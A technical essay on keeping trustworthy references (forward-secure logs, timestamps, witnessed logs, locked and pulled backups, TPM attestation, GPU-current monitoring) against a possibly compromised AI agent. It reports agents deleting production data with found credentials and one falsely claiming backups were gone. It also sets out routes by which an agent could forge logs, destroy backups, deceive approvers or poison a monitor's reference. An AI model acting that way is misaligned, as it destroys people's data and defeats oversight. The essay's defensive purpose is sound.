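Investigators use logs of a machine's activity to date the start of an attack, but these logs often stay on the machine until it next contacts a server. An intruder who takes over the machine also gets its logging key. With *forward integrity*, the intruder can't use this key to forge entries from before the takeover. Ma and Tsudik's *A New Approach to Secure Logging* credits the first definition to Mihir Bellare and Bennet Yee. Their work on it dates from 1997, and they developed the theory in *Forward-Security in Private-Key Cryptography* (2001).

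Schneier and Kelsey, in *Cryptographic Support for Secure Logs on Untrusted Machines*, give a practical design. The logging machine and a trusted machine elsewhere share a secret starting key $A_0$. When the logging machine writes entry $j$, with content $D_j$, it computes three values. (The original also encrypts the entries, which doesn't matter here.)

$$Y_j = H(Y_{j-1} \| D_j), \qquad Z_j = \mathrm{MAC}_{A_j}(Y_j), \qquad A_{j+1} = H(A_j).$$

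$Y_j$ is a hash chain that depends on every entry so far. $Z_j$ is a message authentication code, a tag that only someone with the key $A_j$ can compute or check. The machine then erases $A_j$ and keeps only its hash, $A_{j+1}$, as the key for the next entry.

An intruder who arrives after entry 1,000 finds the key $A_{1001}$. To forge entry 1,000, he would need $A_{1000}$, and he can't work backwards from a hash to the value that produced it. The trusted machine still has $A_0$, so it can compute every key in turn and check the whole log.

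From entry 1,001 onwards the intruder can write whatever he likes, and Schneier and Kelsey say that no security measure can prevent this. He can also delete earlier entries. Ma and Tsudik describe a truncation attack, in which he removes the last entries before his arrival, the ones most likely to show how he got in. The remaining entries still pass verification, so the trusted machine can detect the deletion only if it can tell how many entries there should be. Most systems write entries when something happens, so a period without entries isn't suspicious in itself.

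Ma and Tsudik also found that a partial check can miss altered entries. The intruder changes some old entries, recomputes the chain of $Y$ values and adds new entries with valid tags. The altered entries no longer match their tags, but a reviewer who has the trusted machine check only the newest tag will accept the log. The trusted machine detects the changes when it receives all the entries and checks every tag. To prevent both attacks, Ma and Tsudik propose combining all the tags into a single running tag and erasing the individual ones. An intruder who wants to drop the last ten entries would then have to remove their tags from the running tag, which he can't do because he doesn't have them.

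All of these schemes assume that the machine seals an entry before the intruder can reach it. *Faster Yet Safer*, by Hoang, Wu and Yuan, explains why this often fails on Linux. The operating system's kernel puts each log message in a queue, and a separate program seals it later. An attacker can lengthen the queue by triggering a burst of events, then gain full control of the machine and edit the incriminating messages before they are sealed. Paccagnella and colleagues demonstrated this attack in 2020, and according to Hoang and colleagues it broke every secure logging system then in use on Linux. The fix is to seal messages before they enter the queue, but the sealing has to be very fast. Hoang and colleagues' best version, which also uses a single running tag, takes 205 nanoseconds for a 256-byte message.

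An AI agent that administers the logging machine is harder to guard against than an intruder who arrives later. Forward integrity depends on old keys having been deleted, and an agent that was there when the log began could have saved $A_0$ and used it to rewrite the log from the first entry. Backups can also expose keys. A full copy of the machine from Monday contains Monday's logging key, so anyone who can read that copy can forge entries from Monday on. The office should therefore run the logging program under a principal that the agent can't control and leave the current key out of its backups. If the machine has a fast and reliable connection to a trusted one, Schneier and Kelsey recommend the simpler method of forwarding entries immediately, which Mandiant also advises.

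### Stolen signing keys

Whoever holds a signing key can write any date in a document before signing it, so a valid signature does not prove the date. For example, a thief who steals an organization's key in June can sign an altered reference dated January, and the signature will still be valid.

An independent timestamp distinguishes signatures made before a signing key was stolen from later forgeries. Bayer and colleagues show that a document and its signature remain good evidence after the theft if somebody timestamped the pair before it, when only the key's legitimate owner could have produced the signature. After the theft, the organization announces a cutoff date and tells users to reject any signature without a timestamp from before that date. The same method keeps an archive verifiable after its hash functions weaken or its keys expire.

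The cutoff has to precede the theft, but the organization may know only when it discovered the theft. If it found out in June but the thief may have had the key since March, a signature with an April timestamp is doubtful even though the timestamp is genuine. If an AI agent had permission to use the key, the conservative cutoff is the day it received that permission. The timestamping service must also be out of the thief's reach. A company that runs its own service and keeps the timestamping key on the same server as its signing key could lose both in one intrusion.

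A public log helps the owner discover the theft. Website owners can watch certificate logs for certificates in their name that they didn't order, and a publisher of software or models could watch for signatures it didn't make. This works only if users reject anything that isn't in the log, since otherwise the thief would not log his forgeries.

### Logs that show different readers different histories

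A log operator could show the office a log whose fifth entry is the hash of the genuine instruction file, and show an auditor another log whose fifth entry is the hash of an altered file. Each log has its own root, and the office and the auditor each receive valid inclusion and consistency proofs, so neither can find anything wrong alone.

Laurie and colleagues acknowledge that a misbehaving log can evade their checks in this way, and conclude that users have to treat each log as a trusted third party. An earlier draft by Laurie said that comparing tree roots and consistency proofs would detect such a log efficiently. That is correct if readers compare them, but the standard doesn't specify how they should do so. If the office and the auditor exchange roots and find two different signed roots for the same number of entries, they can show anyone the pair as proof of fraud. Crosby and Wallach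 suggest that auditors pass roots among themselves, or that the operator publish each root where everyone sees the same one.

A log can also have witnesses, independent parties who sign its roots. Each witness remembers the last root it signed and signs a new one only after receiving a consistency proof between the two. Readers accept a root only if enough witnesses have signed it. Say there are $n$ witnesses and readers require $q$ signatures. Two conflicting roots need $2q$ signatures between them, so at least

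$$2q - n$$

witnesses must have signed both, which an honest witness never does. With ten witnesses and seven required signatures, the operator would need four dishonest ones, and the log would keep working with three of them offline. If readers required only five signatures, the operator could show one version to five honest witnesses and the other version to the remaining five, and no one would have broken a rule.

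Only independent witnesses should be counted. If an AI company runs ten witnesses on one cloud account, and its coding agent has the password, the agent can produce all ten signatures. A realistic count would group witnesses by who can change the software they run, and treat each group as one witness. Two witnesses at different companies may also belong in the same group if both install updates written by the same model.

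### Publishers who sign an altered state

These measures still fail if the office agent adds its forwarding rule before the administrator computes the hashes. He then signs the altered instruction file in good faith, and the timestamp, log and witnesses will not reveal the change.

The only remedy is to examine the state before capture. If the administrator reads the file, approves it and then asks for a hash, the agent can change the file before it is hashed. The administrator should instead copy the file to a machine the agent can't reach, compute the hash there, review that copy, and then sign the same hash. A second reviewer who computes the hash independently makes it harder for the agent to deceive either of them. For an instruction file of a few pages, this takes an afternoon at most. For weights, which people can't read, review is far less effective.

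### Signing AI models

These methods can be used for AI models as well as websites and office files. Laurie and colleagues note that their kind of log could hold any binary data, given some rule about what to admit. A model's publisher can hash all its files, sign either a list of the hashes or the root of a hash tree built from them, and enter the signature in a public log. Signing the set as a whole is safer than signing each file separately, because with separate signatures an attacker could combine the weights from one release with the configuration from another, and each signature would still be valid.

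The Model Signing project of the Open Source Security Foundation, an industry body, provides tools that sign a list of hashes of a model's files. The tools can use Sigstore, a public service that links a signature to the signer's online identity and records the signature in an append-only log. A user who downloads the model can then check that the files are the ones the named publisher signed.

The protection depends less on how many publishers sign than on how the software that loads a model treats unsigned ones. Laurie and colleagues intend browsers eventually to refuse certificates that are not in a log, and according to a draft from the IETF, which develops internet standards, existing policies often require signed timestamps from at least two logs. The loading software would have to apply a similar rule. If it loads unsigned weights with only a warning, an attacker who can replace the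 weights can also delete the signature, and in an automated system nobody is there to read the warning. The expected publisher's name must also be fixed in advance, because an attacker can sign altered weights under their own identity and enter them in the same log.

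## Storing a reference where the system cannot change it

A timestamped hash can't prevent deletion. If the office agent deletes Monday's folder, the administrator has nothing to restore. He has to keep the copy outside the agent's reach, which means considering every way the agent could alter or destroy it.

### Routes to a stored copy

The agent might edit the stored files directly. It might also delete them. Many systems treat deletion as a separate permission, so the agent may be able to empty a folder whose files it can't edit. Or it might change the retention settings. If it cuts the backup retention period from a year to a week, the backup service itself will delete the older copies, and the log will show only routine housekeeping.

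An attacker with stolen administrator credentials can do all of this at once. *Agent resilience in practice* (2026), a post by the backup vendor Cohesity, describes how OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face using a previously unknown software flaw and stolen credentials, then spent four and a half days in its production systems. One credential exposed there gave administrator rights over a whole cluster of machines.

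Encrypting backups stops a thief from reading them, but if the only key is on the machine that the agent controls, the agent can make the whole archive unreadable by deleting the key. An intruder can also use a key kept beside the data. Kim and Spafford noticed this problem in another integrity checker, ATP, which encrypted its database to prevent unauthorized updates. Either a person had to enter the key for every check, or the key had to be in the file system, where an intruder could find it.

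An AI system can also reach the reference through the backup software, which reads everything and usually has the right to delete expired copies. Whoever controls it can skip a file, stop the backups, or write damaged copies that nobody notices until a restoration fails. An agent that maintains this software can do all this without stealing a password. It can also get people to act for it, for instance by asking a colleague to free up space on the backup disk, or by convincing the administrator that a good copy no longer exists.

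### How often intruders target backups

Ransomware attackers have a reason to destroy backups. According to Geetoo's *A ransomware attack doesn’t start with encryption. It starts with wiping backups*, a vendor's blog post, 69% of organizations suffered a ransomware attack in the previous year, and 89% of those said the attackers had targeted their backups. The figures probably come from Veeam, which also sells backup software, since Tech Edition's *Veeam report reveals nearly 70% of organisations still targeted by ransomware* (2025) describes a Veeam survey with a matching figure for attacks. Both companies benefit if readers worry about their backups, and the 89% may include attacks that didn't destroy any.

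Sophos' *The State of Ransomware 2026* (2026) gives a better idea of how many victims can still restore their data. The security company surveyed 2,158 organizations hit by ransomware. Among the 1,214 whose data the attackers encrypted, 66% used backups to recover, up from 54% a year earlier, and 48% paid the ransom and got data back. Some did both. The third that didn't use backups may have lost them or never had any.

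Sophos also found that 23% of the attacks began with compromised credentials. In 97% of those cases, the victim had multi-factor authentication (a second proof of identity, such as a code) on at least some systems, so an organization can't assume that a second login step will keep an intruder out of its backup account.

Successful attacks on backups can do serious harm. ITWeb reports that in June 2024, during a public health crisis, attackers encrypted the operational systems of South Africa's National Health Laboratory Service and destroyed its backups.

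### Two coding agents that deleted live data

AI agents have put backups at risk without any apparent intent to destroy them. In July 2025 Jason Lemkin, who runs SaaStr, a community for software businesses, was building an app with the AI agent of Replit, a coding platform. SaaStr says the agent deleted the app's live, or production, database, which held records of 1,206 executives and more than 1,196 companies. The agent had direct access because the development and production versions of the app shared a database, which Lemkin's team hadn't realized.

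The agent then falsely told Lemkin that it had destroyed every version of the database. Replit kept checkpoints of each project, and The Stack quotes Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, as saying that a customer could restore an entire project with one click. Fortune (2025) reports that Lemkin recovered the data manually and suspected that the agent had either invented its answer or not known about the recovery options. SaaStr gives some support to the second explanation, reporting that the agent had no access to Replit's documentation on backups. SaaStr also says the false claim nearly prevented the recovery.

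The Stack doubts whether such a quickly built project counts as "production". It notes that Lemkin didn't publish his exact prompts and that Replit's public documentation described the rollback feature. Neither SaaStr nor The Stack describes any attempt by the agent to delete the checkpoints, so their survival doesn't show that they were beyond its reach. Replit has since separated the databases. According to its documentation, the agent's sessions connect to the development database, and a published app uses another one.

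An agent at PocketOS, a small company that makes software for car rental firms, did more damage. *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*, by the founder Jer Crane, describes what happened on Friday 24 April 2026. The agent, the coding tool Cursor running Claude Opus 4.6, was doing a routine task in the company's staging environment, a test version of the system. It ran into a credential problem and tried to fix it by deleting a volume, a unit of storage, at the cloud provider Railway. To do this, it searched for an access token, a kind of password for programs, and found one in an unrelated file. Crane had created the token to manage web domains and didn't know that the token could delete anything.

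The deletion took nine seconds. According to Railway's documentation, wiping a volume also deleted its backups, and the most recent copy Crane could recover was three months old. He restored it and spent Saturday helping his customers reconstruct their bookings from payment records, calendars and confirmation emails.

In *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, Abdelwahab gives Railway's side. The token had access to the whole account, the broadest level available, and he concedes that the token creation process steered users towards it. Customers who deleted a volume through Railway's website had 48 hours to undo it, but the agent's command took effect immediately. It also made the backups "look unavailable". Railway kept separate disaster backups at another site, whether or not customers had set up their own, and it eventually recovered all the data. Abdelwahab doesn't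 say which copies it used.

Crane's token could delete the database and remove his access to its backups, so he lost the use of both at once. Only Railway's staff could get the data back, and more than 30 hours after the deletion they still couldn't tell him whether they would succeed. Railway now delays all volume deletions, including those of backups, by 48 hours. That may be enough for a live database, because customers soon complain when it disappears. But if an agent deletes only the backups, weeks could pass before anyone looks for them.

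*Volume Removal By Integrated AI Agent*, an unverified complaint by johanstivenrengifo on Railway's forum, describes a similar loss. The user asked Railway's built-in agent to analyse a connection error, and says it deleted a disk holding about 400 MB of database backups.

### Copies under another principal or in another account

In the least separate design, the office keeps the copy on the same machine, but in a backup account's folder that the agent's account cannot write to. The agent then cannot directly change or delete the copy with its ordinary permissions, which is how Chen and colleagues' backups survived. This would also prevent many accidents. But anyone with administrator rights on the machine can override the folder's permissions, change the retention settings or replace the backup program. The agent could gain those rights from a password or token it finds on the disk, so the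 administrator needs to search for stray credentials before relying on this design.

A separately administered account, for instance with another cloud provider, protects the copy even if the agent gains control of the office's machine. The machine's administrator password doesn't work there, and the retention settings can be changed only from inside that account. The office has to check how someone who lost the password would regain access, because if the provider sends reset links to a mailbox that the agent reads, the agent can reset the password itself. The separation also fails if one person administers both accounts from one laptop, or if the backup program on the office's machine holds a credential that can delete files in the other account.

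Neither design protects against an authorized administrator who makes a mistake or believes a false request. That protection requires storage that rejects some commands even from authorized administrators.

### Self-securing storage

*Self-Securing Storage*, by Strunk, Goodson and colleagues at Carnegie Mellon University, presented a storage device of this kind in 2000. An ordinary disk carries out any command from the operating system, so an intruder who controls the operating system controls the disk. The researchers' prototype, S4, moved the protection into the device, which runs its own software and treats the operating system as possibly compromised.

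When the operating system sends S4 a request to overwrite a file, the device writes the new data elsewhere and moves the old version to a history pool. It handles deletions the same way. It keeps a version after every modification, because a compromised operating system can't be relied on to signal when a version is complete. Each old version stays in the pool for a guaranteed period, called the detection window. The device also records every request it receives, along with the user and machine that sent it.

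If the office agent's files had been on such a device, adding the forwarding rule on Wednesday would have created a new version of the instruction file. On Friday the administrator could have read Tuesday's version and ordered the device to copy it forward as the current one. Investigators would still have had the altered version, along with any log entries the agent had deleted and any tools it had stored briefly and then removed. A nightly backup would probably have missed those tools.

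Strunk and colleagues estimated how long a 10 GB history pool, a fifth of a typical large disk at the time, would last. They used data from three published studies of file systems:

| Data written | Estimated detection window |
|---|---|
| 1 GB a day | 10 days |
| 143 MB a day | over 70 days |
| 110 MB a day | over 90 days |

In a test on a week's copies of S4's own source code, storing only the compressed differences between versions made storage five times as efficient. That would extend the window to a projected 50 to 470 days, depending on the workload, but the prototype didn't yet store differences.

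The prototype ran about as fast as ordinary file servers in two benchmarks, one imitating a mail server and the other a software build. Recording the requests slowed it by 1% to 3%. Reclaiming the space of expired versions slowed it more. In the researchers' example, current data fill 60% of a disk and old versions another 20%. Reclaiming space then reduces performance by 53%, compared with 43% without the old versions. The researchers add this difference of ten percentage points to the slowdown from recording requests to get their overall figure of less than 13%. That figure covers only the extra slowdown compared with a similar system without protection, so a busy S4 device could be slowed by far more than 13% in total. The slowdown from reclaiming space largely disappears if the device can do this work while idle.

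An intruder can attack the history pool by filling it. The device could then discard the oldest versions, but those may be the ones the intruder wants to destroy. If it stopped keeping versions, investigators could no longer separate the intruder's changes from later legitimate ones, and if it refused further changes, nobody could work. Strunk and colleagues therefore have the device look for suspicious amounts of writing and slow down the machine responsible, to give a person time to intervene. They left open how well this would work. A machine writing 50 MB a second would fill 10 GB in 200 seconds, which is easy to notice. An agent that quadrupled the usual 143 MB a day would attract less attention and still cut the window from about 70 days to 18.

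### Locks that administrators can lift

S4's administrators can shorten the detection window and erase parts of the history. Strunk and colleagues suggest protecting the commands for doing so with a physical switch on the device or with well-guarded cryptographic keys. The switch is safer when the suspect is an AI agent, because the agent might find a key in a file but would need somebody's help to flip a switch.

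Write-once storage blocks changes and deletion until a set date, but its protection also depends on whether anyone can override the block. If an administrator can lift the lock, it still stops ordinary accounts from overwriting the data, deleting it or changing its retention period, but someone with stolen administrator credentials can remove the lock and then the data. Cohesity requires two people to approve critical changes to its write-once copies. An agent would then have to deceive both people or take over both accounts. Deceiving two people may not be much harder than deceiving one if both rely on the agent's own explanation when approving requests.

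If nobody can lift a lock before it expires, stealing credentials or persuading staff is not enough to change or delete the files it protects. But the office can't correct mistakes during that time either. It can't remove confidential records that someone stored by accident, and an agent with permission to add files could fill the storage with junk that the office has to pay for until the lock expires. A sensible compromise is to use this kind of lock for a few small, important references, such as hashes and instruction files, and a lock that staff can lift for large daily backups.

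Even an absolute lock protects only the copies already in storage, and only until it expires. An agent could stop the backup program from making new copies and wait for the locks on the old ones to expire, so the storage system should raise an alarm when an expected copy doesn't arrive. The lock also depends on a clock, and if an intruder can move that clock forward by a year, the storage system may treat the lock as expired. The lock doesn't help if the decryption key is lost. An office that uses a cloud provider should find out what happens to locked data if somebody closes the account or stops paying for it.

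### Tripwire and offline media

A physical barrier doesn't depend on permissions. Kim and Spafford released Tripwire in November 1992, after a series of internet break-ins in which administrators struggled to find everything the intruders had left behind. They considered three places for its database of file fingerprints. A remote intruder can't alter a paper printout, but a program can't easily read it either. A file on an ordinary disk makes automatic checks possible, but the intruder may change it. They preferred read-only media, which a program can read and an intruder can't write to.

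They still wanted people to be able to read the database, so that an administrator could compare it with a printed copy. They also wanted it to contain nothing that would help an intruder defeat the check. Administrators could then make as many copies as they liked, and software publishers could distribute a database with their products.

Read-only media are hard to update because someone has to prepare and install a new version each time. Kim and Spafford allowed administrators to update single entries without regenerating the whole database, but replacing the old database still required a safe procedure. The checking program needs protection too. In *Linux Security Cookbook*, Barrett, Silverman and Byrnes (2003) explain how to put the Tripwire program and its keys on a CD-ROM or a write-protected disk.

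Remote writes, deletion commands, changed retention settings and stolen passwords can't alter a read-only disc in a drive. Someone in the room can still swap it for another disc, and the agent may be able to interfere while the administrator prepares a new one.

Disconnected media, such as the removable disk that the office's administrator locked away on Monday, are out of reach in the same way, and they can hold full copies. But an ordinary removable disk is writable whenever someone plugs it in, and an agent might ask a colleague to do that for a quick check. If the administrator connects the same disk every Monday to add a new copy, a compromised machine can erase all the earlier copies in a few minutes. Rotating several disks and connecting only one at a time limits the loss, as does using write-once discs.

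Some vendors, including Cohesity, describe their protected copies as having a virtual air gap. The separation depends on software, so it can fail if someone gains control of that software. A disk in a drawer doesn't have this weakness, but a tape library with a robotic loader does if the agent can control the robot.

### Copies held by an outside party

An outside party, such as a law firm or a specialized storage company, can hold a copy that no one can delete with the office's credentials, so the office's staff can't destroy it by mistake either. But someone could still persuade the outside party's staff to delete it, and they may know the office only through email. An agent with access to the administrator's mailbox could send them a convincing request. The contract should require a phone call to a named person and a waiting period before the outside party deletes anything.

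The outside party can read the copy unless the office encrypts it. If it does, the office has to keep the key somewhere the agent can't reach. If the only key is on the office's machine, losing that machine makes the outside copy unreadable. The two organizations may also be less separate than they look, for instance if they use the same cloud provider or the same AI agent manages storage for both.

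The terms of recovery matter as well. Railway had copies that Crane couldn't delete, but he had no promise of when, or whether, he would get them back. Railway's documentation now recommends that customers also keep database exports under their own control. An office can easily give a 32-byte hash to a dozen outsiders, but it should choose the holders of full copies more carefully and agree with them in advance on how quickly they will return the data.

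### One-way writing and copying by pull

Storage can accept new copies from a machine without letting that machine change the copies already there. This matters because something has to write the copy, so complete separation may be impossible. If the agent's machine sends its files to the storage, it needs a connection and a credential, and an attacker on the machine can use both.

In *one-way writing*, the storage accepts new files but does not let the sender overwrite, delete or list old ones. The storage has to assign each file's name and date itself, because a sender who can reuse a name may be able to replace Monday's copy with a new file called "Monday". A compromised agent could still send a false copy on Thursday, but the storage would save it as Thursday's and leave Monday's unchanged.

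Hardware can enforce the direction too. A *data diode* is a link that physically carries data only one way, such as an optical fibre with a transmitter at one end and only a receiver at the other, so the agent's machine can't get a reply or read what's in storage. The sender also gets no confirmation that the data arrived. It therefore usually has to send extra data that the receiver can use to repair errors, and a person has to check on the receiving side that the copies are complete. A diode alone doesn't prevent old copies from being overwritten, and they can still be deleted if the receiving program carries out a deletion command sent through the link.

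In *copying by pull*, a separate backup machine logs in to the agent's machine, reads the files and stores them. In the usual arrangement, push, the machine being backed up logs in to the storage and sends its files. With pull, the agent's machine needs no credential for the storage, so an agent searching its own disk, as the one at PocketOS did, would find no token that opens the backups. The backup machine uses a read-only account on the agent's machine, accepts no incoming connections, and follows a schedule that the agent can't change.

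With pull, the backup machine can read everything on the machines it copies, so a thief who breaks into it gets all their data at once. Encrypting each copy with a public key reduces this risk, provided the private key needed to decrypt it is kept on a disk in a safe. Because the machines being copied may be hostile, the backup machine should also store their files without opening them and limit how much it accepts in a day. An agent with administrator rights on its own machine can block the backup machine's account, but the missing copy should then set off an alarm.

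Having the backup machine pull the files also doesn't prevent redirected reads, because an agent that controls its machine's operating system can give the backup machine clean files while using altered ones.

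## Measuring a suspect system and comparing it with the reference

An agent that can give clean files to a backup machine can also give them to a checking program, so on Friday the administrator read the agent's disk from a separate, clean computer. But a disk doesn't show what was running in memory on Wednesday, and the office can't remove a disk from another company's data centre, where many AI models run. In such cases investigators can use a security chip that records what the machine loads, measure the electric current its processor draws with a probe, or compare the model's answers with answers they stored earlier.

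### Measured boot

A *Trusted Platform Module* (TPM) is a security chip that can keep a record of the software a computer loads as it starts. The record is in the chip's Platform Configuration Registers, each of which holds one hash. Software can't write a value of its choice into a register. As Haab (2025) explains in *Trusted Platform Module (TPM)*, it can only *extend* the register: the chip joins the new measurement $m$ to the old value and stores the hash of the two:

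$$R_{\text{new}} = H(R_{\text{old}} \,\|\, m).$$

RFC 9334, by Birkholz, Thaler and colleagues, *Remote ATtestation procedureS (RATS) Architecture*, gives an example with three programs. Startup code in read-only memory starts a bootloader, which starts the kernel, the core of the operating system. Each program measures the next one before handing over control. Suppose such a machine has a TPM register that begins at zero, and let $h_b$ and $h_k$ be the hashes of the bootloader and the kernel. The register then goes through two values:

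$$R_1 = H(0 \,\|\, h_b), \qquad R_2 = H(R_1 \,\|\, h_k).$$

If an intruder has replaced the kernel, the bootloader hashes the altered version before starting it, and the register ends at a different value, $R_2'$. The altered kernel now controls the machine and can extend the register any number of times. To hide the change, it would need a measurement $x$ for which $H(R_2' \,\|\, x) = R_2$, which is infeasible to find with a secure hash. Arthur and Challener explain in *Platform Configuration Registers* that the register was designed this way because a one-way hash prevents software from removing a measurement. Restarting the machine resets the register, but the bootloader then measures the altered kernel again.

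*Platform Configuration Register (PCR)*, a section of an older book on trusted computing, explains that a single register can summarize any number of measurements and their order. The register can't show which measurements changed, so the machine also keeps an event log that lists them one by one. A checker recomputes the register's value from the log, and if the result matches the value in the chip, the log is accurate. *Measured Boot*, from the manual for the widely used bootloader U-Boot, adds that the results can be checked against those of previous boots, so an earlier boot's log can serve as the trusted reference. In the manual's description, the operating system compares the log with the chip. It is safer to do this on another machine, because an altered operating system could skip the step.

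Measured boot works best for software that rarely changes. The UAPI Group's *Linux TPM PCR Registry* recommends that registers used to grant or refuse something should cover only data known in advance. The office could calculate the expected hash of its instruction file, but not the hash of a memory file that the agent adds notes to all day.

The startup code is a root of trust, which means that nothing measures it and the verifier has to trust what the manufacturer says about it. Birkholz and colleagues also point out that a TPM collects no measurements itself and depends on other software to supply them. Malicious startup code could therefore load an altered bootloader and give the TPM the hash of the genuine one.

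### Who supplies the reference values

In attestation, a TPM signs a report of its register values and a remote machine checks the report. RFC 9334 calls the machine under examination the attester and the machine that judges its report the verifier. A relying party uses the verdict to make decisions, such as whether to let the attester onto a network. The verifier compares the report with reference values from a reference value provider, and an endorser vouches that the attester's hardware measures and signs correctly. The manufacturer typically fills both of these last two roles.

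In the office, the agent's machine would be the attester and a small server that the agent can't reach would be the verifier. The mail server could be the relying party and open the mailbox to the agent only after a favourable verdict. The operating system's publisher would supply the reference value for the kernel. Only the office can supply the reference value for the instruction file, using the hash from Monday's capture.

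Birkholz and colleagues allow one organization or machine to take several roles, which is convenient but can put the anchor back within the suspect system's reach. An agent that maintains the list of reference values can add the hash of an altered instruction file, and an accurate measurement by uncompromised hardware will then match the list. The agent could also edit the verifier's rules so that any kernel passes. The office has to protect both the list and the rules as carefully as it protects Monday's disk.

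The verifier sends a new random number for each check, and the chip includes it in the data it signs, so that an intruder can't pass off an old report from the machine as a current one.

A compromised machine might still forward the random number to a clean machine of the same model and return that machine's report. To prevent this, the verifier can store the public key of the particular machine it wants to check, instead of accepting every machine the manufacturer endorses. In RFC 9334's passport model, the attester receives the verdict and shows it to relying parties, which should refuse verdicts above a certain age because they may be out of date. In the background-check model, the relying party forwards each report to the verifier.

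In *Remote Integrity Verification of Network Devices Containing Trusted Platform Modules*, Fedorkow, Voit and Fitzgerald-McKay set out a procedure for checking the software on network equipment in this way. It could be particularly useful on routers, where intruders leave few other traces.

### Changes after the measurement and physical attacks

Measured boot records each program just before it starts. If an intruder later exploits a flaw in the running kernel, the memory changes but the registers stay the same, so the report still matches. The random number shows only that the chip signed the report recently. The kernel can also measure the program that runs the model, and that program can measure the weights, but each measurement still describes what was present at loading.

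A startup check would have missed the office's attack for the same reason. If the machine had measured the instruction file on Wednesday morning and the agent had added the forwarding rule that afternoon, Wednesday evening's report would have matched Monday's reference. The change would have shown up only after the next restart. Measuring the file each time the agent read it would have revealed the change much sooner.

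Attestation also depends on the hardware keeping its signing key secret. In 2025 researchers showed that people with physical access to a server could extract secrets from trusted hardware by attaching inexpensive equipment to its memory. Intel and AMD replied that their products are not meant to protect against such physical attacks. *Governable AI* (Wang, Liang and colleagues, 2025) also excludes physical attacks. It offers a formal proof that an AI system of unlimited intelligence could not get past its TPM-protected controller, but the proof assumes that the system attacks only through software and networks. That assumption fits an AI agent with no body and no helpers, but not a company that wants to deceive an inspector, because the company has the servers in its own building.

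### A test of attestation for AI agents

In *Agent Trust Infrastructure (ATI)*, Nguyen and Husain (2026) tested a simple form of attestation on AI agents. They simulated eight organizations whose agents handle student records and exchange requests. Before an agent acts, their system compares the agent's model, one of its tools and the hash of its system prompt (the operator's standing instructions) with approved versions. They ran most attacks 75 times, repeating each combination of five agent models and five wordings three times.

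| Attack | Stopped before the check was added | Stopped afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Another model replaces the approved one | 0% | 100% |
| A poisoned tool replaces the approved one | 81% | 100% |
| Someone alters the system prompt | 27% | 100% |
| Data the agent reads contains hidden instructions | 52% | 52% |

The perfect scores follow almost directly from the design, because each of the first three attacks changes a value and the check refuses any agent whose value differs from the approved one. Other models or wordings can't change the result, since the comparison takes place before the request reaches the model. The tests confirm that the code works, but a 100% score is little evidence of how well it would stop attackers who adapt. For example, Nguyen and Husain identify the tool by its module and function name, so a poisoned version that kept both names would presumably pass.

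The swapped model still shows why the comparison is useful. The substitute was GPT-3.5-Turbo in every run, and it did the work it was given, so nothing in its behavior revealed the swap. Hidden instructions change none of the three values, and the check made no difference to them. The office's attack began with such instructions. A check of this kind would have missed Wednesday's attachment, but it would have caught the altered instruction file the next time it ran.

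The measurements in the test came from the same process as the agent. Nguyen and Husain have also released a software package in which the calling agent's host computer reports what the agent is running. They acknowledge that the package can't detect false reports from a compromised host, and they suggest TPMs or similar hardware as a remedy but haven't implemented this. The reference values come from the caller's own organization, so another organization that receives a request learns only that the agent is in a state its owner approved.

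### Checking a chip's work from its supply current

A physical measurement doesn't rely on reports from the suspect's software. PowerAlert measured a processor's current to expose a machine that was hiding changes to its memory. Kimpson (2026), in *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, applies the idea to agreements that would restrict the training of AI models. An operator declares what its chips are doing, and an inspector checks whether the operator is also secretly training a model. The inspector first records the current while the chip does permitted work, then uses those recordings as the anchor and looks for later current that differs from them.

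Kimpson clamped a probe to the auxiliary power supply of one Nvidia H200, a chip for AI work, and made 62 recordings totalling 23.4 hours. The declared work was generating text, reading prompts and idling, all with a small language model of 168 million parameters. Other recordings contained training, some of it disguised in one of five ways. For example, the training could alternate with declared work, or run beside it as a second process using capacity the declared work left spare.

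A program divides the current into five-second windows and describes each with 25 numbers, chosen so that they don't depend on the current's strength. A statistical model fitted only to declared work then scores how unusual each window is. Kimpson set the alarm threshold at the score exceeded by 5% of the windows in separate recordings of declared work. The reference therefore consists of the recordings used to fit the model (the fit) and those used to set the threshold (the threshold set).

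With a complete reference, the check flagged at least 99.9% of the windows for every kind of disguised training, although it had been given no examples of training. Kimpson then ran it continuously over recordings from another day, in which training alternated with text generation, and required three flagged windows out of five for an alarm. It detected all 188 scored episodes of training with a median delay of 3 seconds. The episodes lasted from 5 seconds to 4 minutes. It raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours of declared work.

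The false-alarm result is weaker than it sounds, because the chip was idle for all but half an hour of those 8.8 hours. For text generation alone, the 95% upper bound is 6.3 false alarms an hour. The disguises also weren't adapted to the detector. Kimpson reports that an earlier detector, which learned from labelled examples of training, caught only 43% of one disguise it hadn't seen, and Kimpson's recordings don't include that disguise. The recordings cover only one chip and one small model, while the largest training runs use many chips.

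An alarm means only that the chip is doing something undeclared. The monitor was in alarm 99.8% of the time while the chip ran ordinary calculations unrelated to AI. Kimpson compares an alarm to an anomaly under nuclear safeguards, which leads to an investigation and may have an innocent explanation.

### Loud and silent failures

Kimpson then damaged the reference on purpose, to find out whether an inspector would notice. Leaving out some of the declared work had opposite effects, depending on which part of the reference lacked it:

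| Work in the fit | Work in the threshold set | Hidden training episodes | Alarms on declared work |
|---|---|---|---|
| Generating, reading, idling | Generating, idling | All 188 detected | One in 8.8 hours |
| Generating | Generating | 164 of 188 began during an alarm | In alarm for 99.97% of idle time |
| Generating | Generating, idling | All 188 missed | None |

In the second row, the model was trained without data from an idle chip and flagged idling as suspicious. Kimpson calls this a loud failure. The monitor is useless, but the inspector can tell from the constant alarms that something is wrong with it.

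The third row shows a silent failure. Idling was still unfamiliar to the model and scored very high, but its recordings were now among those used to set the threshold. Although these were genuine recordings of permitted work, they raised the threshold from 0.629 to 0.786, above the score for hidden training, which went undetected. An inspector would have seen no alarm, just as with a working monitor that had nothing to detect.

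An operator could deliberately cause a silent failure by training a model while the inspector records the reference. The threshold set had 340 windows, about 28 minutes of current. When Kimpson added 18 windows of training, or 90 seconds, detection of the best-hidden run fell to zero. Those 18 windows made up just over 5% of the new total of 358, so the 5% rule moved the threshold up among the training scores. Adding training to the data used for the fit can also work. When training made up 7% of that data, the monitor missed every window of a full fine-tuning run, in which the operator continues to train an existing model.

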